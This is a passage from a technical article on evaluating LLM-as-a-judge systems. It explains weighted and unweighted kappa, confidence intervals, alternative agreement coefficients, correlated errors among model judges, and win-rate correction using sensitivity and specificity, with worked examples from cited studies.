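- The judge's threshold for "yes" was strict. It gave 75 percent of GPT-4o's rewrites a score of at least 3, which means largely equivalent, but accepted only 20 percent. An expert who accepts a largely equivalent rewrite could give the same score as the judge and still disagree about acceptance.

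A weighted kappa can also be high when one rater is consistently harsher than the other. Suppose an expert gives 25 answers each of the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge always scores one level lower. They never give the same score, and their ordinary kappa is −0.23. The average squared difference is 1, and the average expected by chance is 3.5, so the quadratic-weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71, slightly above the RECITE figure. If the pass mark is 3, the judge fails 25 answers that the expert passes, a quarter of the total.

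Weighted kappa is the right figure if researchers use the scores as a scale, for example by averaging them. If they use the judge to accept or reject answers, they need the kappa for that decision, even if it is low.

Weighting disagreements by their size doesn't change kappa when there are only two labels. It can help in pairwise selection with ties, because a tie lies between a win for A and a win for B. With quadratic weights, a disagreement between a tie and a win counts a quarter as much as a disagreement over which answer won.

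### How precise a kappa is

A kappa from a sample of pairs has a margin of error, which many studies leave out. An approximate standard error is:

SE(κ) ≈ √[p_o(1 − p_o)/n] / (1 − p_e)

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The table applies the formula to the example with systems X and Y, where raw agreement is 0.90, for two sample sizes.

| Labels | Kappa | Interval with 50 pairs | Interval with 200 pairs |
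|---|---|---|---|
| First or second | 0.80 | 0.63 to 0.97 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| System X or Y | 0.44 | −0.02 to 0.91 | 0.21 to 0.68 |

Fifty pairs are barely enough for a rough estimate of kappa when the labels are balanced, and almost useless when they are skewed. Skewed labels raise the expected agreement, p_e, and dividing by the smaller 1 − p_e magnifies the uncertainty in raw agreement. To narrow the margin of error to ±0.1, the researchers would need about 140 pairs with position labels and about 1,070 with system labels.

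The formula treats the expected agreement as a known number, although it comes from the same sample. A bootstrap is better, especially for skewed labels. It draws many random samples from the pairs with replacement, recalculates kappa on each and takes the middle 95 percent of the results.

Pairs that share a question or a document are not independent, so the researchers should resample whole questions or documents. For their main results, Piccioli and colleagues resampled whole court rulings 10,000 times, which kept issues from the same ruling together.

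Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, found in simulations that weighted kappa needs a minimum of between 20 and 100 cases, depending on the number of levels, for its standard error to be reliable. Meeting that minimum doesn't guarantee a narrow confidence interval.

### Where the verbal labels come from

Many papers describe kappa values with words such as "moderate" or "substantial". These labels come from Richard Landis and Gary Koch's *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977).

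| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch gave no evidence for where they set the boundaries between their labels for kappa, and other writers have set them elsewhere. Joseph Fleiss called anything above 0.75 excellent and anything below 0.40 poor. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), an article in a nursing journal, treats values above 0.6 as high agreement. Users of Krippendorff's alpha, which is almost the same as kappa for two raters and many items, often accept values between 0.667 and 0.8 only for tentative conclusions. A value of 0.70 is therefore substantial on Landis and Koch's scale, high according to the nursing article, and enough only for tentative conclusions by the standard often used for alpha.

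Terms such as "moderate" and "substantial" also don't account for anything else that changes kappa. In the example with systems X and Y, agreement on the same choices is "moderate" with one set of labels and "substantial" with the other. With 50 pairs, the interval for kappa with system labels runs from "poor" to "almost perfect".

Kappa also depends on the number of labels. Suppose two raters each give the right label 85 percent of the time, make independent mistakes and use all labels equally often. Their kappa is 0.49 ("moderate") with two labels, 0.60 with three and 0.66 ("substantial") with five, although their accuracy is the same in each case.

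An expert baseline, like the one in the RECITE study, is a better guide than a word from the table.

### Other coefficients

Several other coefficients estimate chance agreement differently. They give nearly the same value as kappa when there are two labels and both raters use them about equally often, so the choice of coefficient rarely matters in pairwise selection with randomised labels. It does matter when some labels are used much more often than others, which is common in single grading and when the labels are system names.

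The table compares the coefficients on three examples from above. For the legal summaries, it treats 4 and 5 as the only possible scores.

| Coefficient | Judge that agrees on 170 X and 10 Y | Judge that always picks X | Form of the legal summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.44 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
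| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.74 |

**PABAK** (prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa) sets the expected agreement at 1/k for k labels. With two labels it is 2p_o − 1, the same as kappa with random position labels. It is simple and doesn't drop sharply when one label dominates. But it depends only on raw agreement, so it can't be used to detect a judge that always picks X.

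**Gwet's AC1** assumes that raters agree by chance only on items where at least one of them guesses, and that guessing is rare when labels are skewed. For two labels, the expected agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of one label. This is highest when labels are balanced and falls towards zero as they become skewed, the opposite of what happens with kappa. AC2 is the version that gives partial credit for near misses.

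AC1 gives a sensible result for the legal summaries, where both experts had good reason to give high scores. However, it scores the judge that always picks X slightly higher than the judge that finds half of the questions on which Y is better. A rater whose labels are skewed may be using one label out of habit rather than judging carefully.

*LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) recommends AC2 and rank correlations for skewed ratings. Rank correlations measure whether two raters put items in the same order. The study compared six models with human raters on legal search results and answers, scored from 1 to 4 at the information company Bloomberg. The results for three of the models show how much the coefficients differ.

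| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 2 70B | Prometheus 2 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| AC2, quadratic weights | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |

GPT-4o comes first on every measure, but the order of the other two depends on the measure. Llama 2 70B ranked the items much as people did but rarely gave the same score, perhaps because it was harsher or more lenient than they were. GPT-4o's alpha is twice its kappa, probably because alpha counted near misses as partial agreement and kappa did not. Much of the difference between coefficients in this table therefore seems to come from counting partial agreement rather than from the correction for chance. The figures alone don't show that using AC2 to select judges leads to better ones.

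**Fleiss' kappa** handles more than two raters, and different people can rate different items. It calculates chance agreement from the label frequencies of all raters combined. With skewed labels, it has the same problem as Cohen's kappa.

A statistic that measures agreement among several raters at once is easy to misuse in a judge study. If researchers put one judge and three experts into a single calculation, only three of the six pairs of raters include the judge, so strong agreement among the experts can hide a poor judge. The statistic works better for measuring how well the experts agree with each other, as a baseline, with the judge's agreement with them calculated separately.

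**Krippendorff's alpha** works with any number of raters and with ordered scales, and corrects slightly for small samples. It also allows missing ratings, so it is practical when each expert rates only some of the pairs. But skewed labels affect it as they do kappa, and its value depends on how heavily the researchers choose to penalise each kind of disagreement, so they need to report that choice.

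The full table of counts is more useful than any one of these coefficients, because a reader can calculate all of them from the table but can't work out the counts, or even the raw agreement, from kappa alone. For two raters and two labels, the table has only four numbers.

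## What agreement shows about correctness

A table of counts shows how often a judge and an expert make the same choice, but not how often that choice is right. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* distinguishes validity, which is agreement with a verified standard, from reliability, which is agreement between two raters.

Suppose every pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer, and each rater has to pick one. When the judge and the expert disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. When they agree, they are either both right or both wrong. This gives:

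judge's error rate + expert's error rate = (1 − p_o) + 2w

Here p_o is the raw agreement and w is the share of pairs on which both pick the wrong answer.

If a judge and an accountant agree on 88 of 100 pairs, their error rates add up to at least 12 percent. Low agreement therefore proves that at least one of them is often wrong. High agreement doesn't prove that either is usually right, because from the counts alone, both could be wrong on any number of the 88 pairs where they agree.

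The range is much narrower if researchers know how accurate the accountant is. If the accountant is right on 95 of the 100 pairs, the judge must be right on 83 to 93 of them. The judge is right on 83 if the accountant is right on all 12 disagreements, and on 93 if the accountant's five mistakes are all among those 12.

### From kappa to accuracy

Without that outside information, researchers have to make assumptions. Let a be the judge's accuracy and b the expert's. Assume that the correct answer comes first half the time, that neither rater favours a position, and that their errors are independent, meaning the judge is no more likely to err on pairs the expert gets wrong than on other pairs.

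1. Both raters are right with probability ab and both are wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), so p_o = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).
2. Expected agreement is 0.5, so κ = 2p_o − 1.
3. Substituting the first equation into the second gives κ = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

Many combinations of accuracies give the same kappa. All of these give about 0.64:

| Judge's accuracy | Expert's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 90% | 90% |
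| 95% | 86% |
| 100% | 82% |
| 82% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% |

A kappa of 0.64 could therefore come from a perfect judge and experts who are wrong on 18 percent of pairs, or from perfect experts and a judge that is wrong on 18 percent. The last row is implausible for ordinary questions, but it could happen on a set of pairs chosen because the wrong answer looks better.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If both raters are wrong on the same 20 percent of pairs and right on the rest, they agree on every pair. Kappa is then 1, although each is only 80 percent accurate. For two equally accurate raters whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes:

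κ = (2a − 1)² + 4ρa(1 − a)

The table shows what a kappa of 0.64 implies about accuracy as the correlation rises.

| Correlation between the raters' errors | Accuracy of each rater |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 87% |
| 0.4 | 82% |
| 0.56 | 71% |
| 0.64 | 50% |

In the last row, both raters do no better than coin tosses, but they tend to go wrong on the same pairs.

### Inferring accuracy from agreement alone

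If three raters make independent errors, you can calculate each one's accuracy without any verified answers. Suppose two accountants agree at a kappa of 0.49, and each agrees with the judge at 0.56. If b is each accountant's accuracy, then (2b − 1)² = 0.49, so each accountant is 85 percent accurate. If a is the judge's accuracy, then 2a − 1 = 0.56/0.7 = 0.8, so the judge is 90 percent accurate.

Latent class analysis is a more general version of this calculation. It assumes that each item belongs to one of two hidden classes and that the raters err independently within each class. It finds the classes and error rates that best explain the raters' choices.

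But the hidden classes may differ from the truth. If the judge and both accountants overlook the April start date in the lease question, the model will treat their shared answer as correct. John Uebersax showed in 1988 that, under fairly general conditions, the true error rates are at least as high as those estimated this way. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers* (Spencer, 2008) explains and extends this result. A later note by Uebersax, *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement* (1989), describes such figures as either direct estimates of accuracy or upper limits on it, depending on how the raters reach their ratings.

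Spencer gives two examples in which researchers could check the inferred error rates. One study gave 666 people three tests for hearing impairment and had a more reliable diagnosis. The other asked 954 university graduates three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a low grade, then checked their answers against official records. The table shows one of the tests and one of the questions.

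| Error | Inferred from agreement | Checked against the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing test finds an impairment that isn't there | 12.9% | 40.1% |
| Hearing test misses an impairment | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Graduate reports a D or F that isn't on record | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Graduate denies a D or F that is on record | 2.1% | 26.2% |

The last row shows that the method can be badly wrong. About a quarter of the graduates with a low grade denied having one, and a similar share denied it when asked for their worst grade. If these were mostly the same people, their answers were consistent, and the model could not distinguish their denials from true answers.

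A study with one judge and one expert can't even produce such an estimate without further assumptions. Spencer points out that the table of counts for two raters has only three independent numbers, while the model has five unknowns.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Most research on shared errors compares models with other models. These comparisons matter most when researchers use a panel of models instead of experts, or treat a stronger model's verdicts as correct labels.

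*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers hundreds of models that answered multiple-choice questions. Their errors were substantially correlated, especially among the more accurate models.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern among judges that choose between two answers. The table shows their results on 400 pairs from RewardBench. The last column gives the number of independent judges whose average vote would be equally precise, which for n judges is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

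| Judges | Mean accuracy | Mean error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 |

GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Under the formula above, two judges with 92 percent accuracy and an error correlation of 0.56 would agree at a kappa of about 0.87. From this kappa, a researcher who assumed independent errors would conclude that each judge was 97 percent accurate.

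Wrong labels in the benchmark may explain part of this correlation, because judges that answer such an item correctly are all marked wrong together. If each judge erred independently on 5 percent of items and 3 percent of the labels were wrong, the judges' measured accuracy would be about 92 percent and their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation among the small open models, but those models make so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels have little effect.

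Shared errors can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs from one category of RewardBench and tested whether the ten small-model judges significantly preferred one set of answers. They found a significant preference in 79 percent of samples when they treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52 percent when they treated each pair as one observation.

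A unanimous panel can be wrong too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent expected for independent voters with the same accuracy.

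In Kohli's results, human raters were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But the correct label was the majority view of 100 people, so a mistake that most of them made counted as correct. This probably makes people's errors look more independent than they are.

### Different designs, same errors

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether judges that work differently make different mistakes. They compared three language-model judges with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The comparison used 5,003 items from seven benchmarks with human labels, and each item paired one answer with one criterion.

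On all seven sets of items with graded scales, Jev and the language-model judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On one set of assistant replies, the mean weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and labels.

Rao and Callison-Burch then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of these sets, 84 in all. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these items, and 242 (96 percent) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Independent errors would have produced an estimated 50.3 percent, based on how often each model gave that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and label. For the Decider's most confident errors, the models repeated the wrong answer in 86.5 percent of verdicts, compared with an expected 47.9 percent.

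These percentages describe only the most confident errors. Many of the labels were also debatable. On the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters had disagreed. The judges may have followed the written criteria while the people followed conventions the criteria left out. Shared training data is another possible cause, and the study can't separate the two.

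The overlap, whatever its cause, limits how much a second judge can improve accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which Jev answers when it is confident and passes the other items to a language model. Even with the best possible confidence threshold, the system was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

Interpreting kappa between a judge and an expert depends on the errors they share, which none of these studies measured. Both can make the same error because they use the same faulty reference answer, as Krumdick and colleagues' design would allow, or because they miss a detail that is easy to overlook.

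### High agreement on a disputed question

High agreement among models can also mean that they resolve a disputed question in the same way. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three qualified examiners and 26 models scored 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar examination. Everyone had the same question, reference answer and official scoring rules.

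Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 for the three examiners' scores and 0.77 for the scores from a panel of Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. Almost all of the difference came from one question.

| Answers scored | Alpha, three examiners | Alpha, three models |
|---|---|---|
| Ten answers to two of the questions | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Five answers to the remaining question | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |

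Three of the five answers to that question reached the right conclusion without citing the legal provision that justifies it. Under the rules, a correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 point if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good, but the rules don't cover missing citations. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave each answer between 6 and 8.

The three models gave these answers between 5.5 and 7 points. Their explanations all mentioned the missing provision that the strict examiner had noticed, but the models treated it as less serious. Of the 26 models, 22 had an average score of at least 5 on the disputed answers. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, with an average of 2.33, and no model consistently scored as low as the examiner did.

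Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that the models reproduce the majority reading and miss the minority one. The study has only three disputed answers and one strict examiner, so it can't show how common the minority reading is among Thai examiners. It does show that the models' higher alpha isn't evidence of better scoring, since the rules don't determine which reading is correct. A researcher who chose a judge by its agreement with the examiners' average would tend to select one that shares the majority's view.

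### Measuring the judge against verified answers

When verified answers exist, researchers can measure the judge's accuracy directly. For a comparison of systems X and Y in which exactly one answer to each question is correct, they need two rates:

- Sensitivity, q₁, is how often the judge picks X when X's answer is correct.
- Specificity, q₀, is how often the judge picks Y when Y's answer is correct.

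Youden's J combines the two rates as J = q₁ + q₀ − 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses or always picks X. Balanced accuracy is the average of q₁ and q₀, which equals (J + 1)/2, so it gives the same information.

J also shows how much of a real difference the judge preserves. If a judge has a J of 0.6 and X's true share of correct answers rises by 10 percentage points, the share of questions on which the judge picks X rises by only 6 points.

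In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend balanced accuracy for choosing a judge. They argue that kappa measures consistency with another rater, so its correction for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. One of their examples compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which violate a safety rule. The kappas in the table are calculated from their counts.

| | Sensitive judge | Cautious judge |
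|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 |
| Acceptable responses passed | 784 of 917 | 848 of 917 |
| Raw accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The cautious judge scores higher on kappa and raw accuracy, while the sensitive judge scores higher on J. Collot and colleagues treat the sensitive judge as the better choice, but its advantage for comparing models is smaller than the difference in J suggests, because its additional false alarms make the measured violation rate noisier. At this violation rate, the added noise almost cancels out the benefit of its higher J, so detecting a small difference between two models would take about as many responses with either judge.

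In a simulation with 100,000 random scenarios, selecting a judge by balanced accuracy found the one that best ranked five models in 75.2 percent of scenarios, compared with 67.5 percent when selecting by raw accuracy. The simulation didn't include kappa, and it drew the judges' error rates evenly between 0 and 1, so many of the judges were far worse than any that researchers would use.

When the labels on the two answers are randomised, each label marks the correct answer half the time, so kappa between the judge and the verified answers equals J exactly. Collot and colleagues also accept plain accuracy for pairwise comparisons because the labels are balanced. In that setting, replacing experts' opinions with verified answers improves the test of the judge far more than replacing kappa with J.

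### Correcting a win rate

Researchers can use sensitivity and specificity to correct a ranking. Let θ be the true share of questions on which X is correct. The judge picks X on most of those questions, and also on some where Y is correct, so its share of verdicts for X is:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges. The formula works only if J is above 0.

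Suppose a judge gives X 60 percent of the wins. The table shows the corrected result for two possible judges.

| | Even-handed judge | Judge that favours X |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| X's share of wins according to the judge | 60% | 60% |
| X's corrected share | 64% | 46% |
| Judge's raw agreement with the correct answers | 85% | 82% |
| Judge's kappa with the correct answers | 0.68 | 0.64 |

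Raw agreement and kappa are similar in the two cases, but X is the better system in one and the worse system in the other. If X is correct on 462 of 1,000 questions and Y on the other 538, the judge that favours X picks it on about 438 of the 462 and about 162 of the 538. X therefore gets 600 wins even though Y is correct more often.

If the judge's two rates are equal and above 0.5, its errors shrink the measured gap between the systems but can't reverse it. Researchers who only want to know which system is better should therefore check whether the two rates differ, even if overall accuracy is high.

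The correction adds uncertainty because the two rates are estimated from a limited number of verified questions, called the calibration set. Suppose the judge that favours X has compared 1,000 pairs, and researchers estimated its rates from 100 questions where X was correct and 100 where Y was. The uncorrected 60 percent has a margin of error of 3 points, which makes X look clearly better. The corrected 46 percent has a margin of about 9 points by Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula, so it doesn't show which system is better.

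They tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers, and treated those votes as the truth. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction reduced the average error in the win rates of all six models. The 95 percent intervals were still 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Researchers with verified labels could also estimate X's win rate from those labels alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the labels alone, for the same number of labels. If X and Y are about equally good and the judge's two rates are equal, both rates must exceed about 85 percent, even with unlimited judge verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met their condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

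### One calibration set for several models

Measuring a judge's error rates once and applying them to every model requires fewer expensive verified labels, but it works only if the judge assesses every model's answers equally well. For example, a judge that misses errors in polished answers will have different error rates for a model that writes polished answers and one that writes terse notes.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where this assumption fails. The judge, Mistral Large, graded answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, one at a time. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's.

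| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts without correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with one shared calibration set | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with a separate set for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the result much worse. The uncorrected difference of −12.7 already favored the wrong model, and the correction divides that difference by J, which is 0.38, giving about −33.

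PPI++ starts from a model's accuracy on its own verified answers and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine that figure. If the judge is poor, the method gives its verdicts little weight. It correctly put Gemma ahead here but overstated the lead about threefold.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, the difference between the two values, and the confidence interval for that difference. A clear difference rules out a shared calibration set, but failing to find one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero. The two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

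Calculating J for each model also requires verified answers from each, which removes much of the saving from sharing a calibration set. Sharing one therefore makes most sense for repeated tests of models on which researchers have already checked the judge.

### Reliability figures that don't measure the judge

Some reliability statistics don't require experts or verified answers. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examined three that researchers might use to describe a judge. As the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against lists of ten points. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on every point was known.

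Zhu calculated each statistic twice, once from the judge's verdicts and once from the correct verdicts. The table shows the results when an answer needs five points to pass.

| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct pass-or-fail decisions | 0.93 | 1 |
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.81 | 0.78 |

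KR-20 measures how consistently the points on a checklist distinguish strong answers from weak ones. It was almost the same for the judge as for a marker that made no errors. The judge even scored higher than that marker on the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy.

These statistics depend heavily on the answers being marked. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7 percent, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates whether an answer that passed would still pass with a different selection of checklist points, so it can help assess the checklist but not the judge.

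The verified answers showed that the judge accepted 10.4 percent of the points missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1 percent of those present. Zhu recommends reporting both error rates and showing, beside any reliability figure, the value that correct verdicts would give.

It is also useful to compare a judge's kappa with the kappa a perfect judge could expect. If the experts are 82 percent accurate, a perfect judge could expect 0.64, so a kappa of 0.60 would be close to that.

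### When expert agreement is strong evidence

Many questions have no verified answer, and then independent expert agreement may be the best evidence available. If a judge and an accountant have independent errors, the probability that they are right when they agree is:

P(correct | agree) = ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

If the judge and the expert are each 90 percent accurate and their errors are independent, they are right on almost 99 percent of the pairs on which they agree. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, this falls to 94 percent.

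Researchers have long used agreement to estimate correctness. In *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, Batchelder and Romney (1988) showed that the correct answers to a test can be reconstructed accurately from the responses of a fairly small group. In *Testing the accuracy of automated classification systems using only expert ratings*, Lehner uses experts' agreement with one another to estimate their accuracy, then estimates the accuracy of a system that may be better than they are.

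The evidence is strong under four conditions:

- The experts are clearly better than chance, including on the close pairs.
- They reach their choices separately, without seeing the judge's verdict or relying on the same unverified reference answer.
- They don't share the judge's biases, such as a preference for polished answers. Researchers can test this with pairs in which the correct answer looks worse.
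- The question has one correct answer, so agreement doesn't merely reflect a shared preference between two defensible ones.

Researchers can strengthen the evidence by asking experts for their own answer before they see the candidates. Two raters who are both wrong always agree when there are two candidates, but independent mistakes rarely coincide when more answers are possible. *Kappa and Rater Accuracy* finds that raw agreement depends on the number of categories as well as on the raters' accuracy. If two raters are each 70 percent accurate, they are right in 84 percent of the cases where they agree when there are two options, and in 98 percent when there are ten options and each wrong one is equally likely to be chosen.

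Verifying a random sample of the matches also helps, because shared errors occur only where the judge and the expert agree, and researchers tend to look at the disagreements instead. If they check 30 of the 88 matches and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 10 percent of such matches are wrong.

On the lease question, an accountant who calculates an expense of 7,875 before reading either candidate gives much stronger evidence for A than one who reads both and prefers A. Two people are unlikely to reach 7,875 by different mistakes. Agreement on 10,500 would be weaker evidence, because both people could have made candidate B's mistake.
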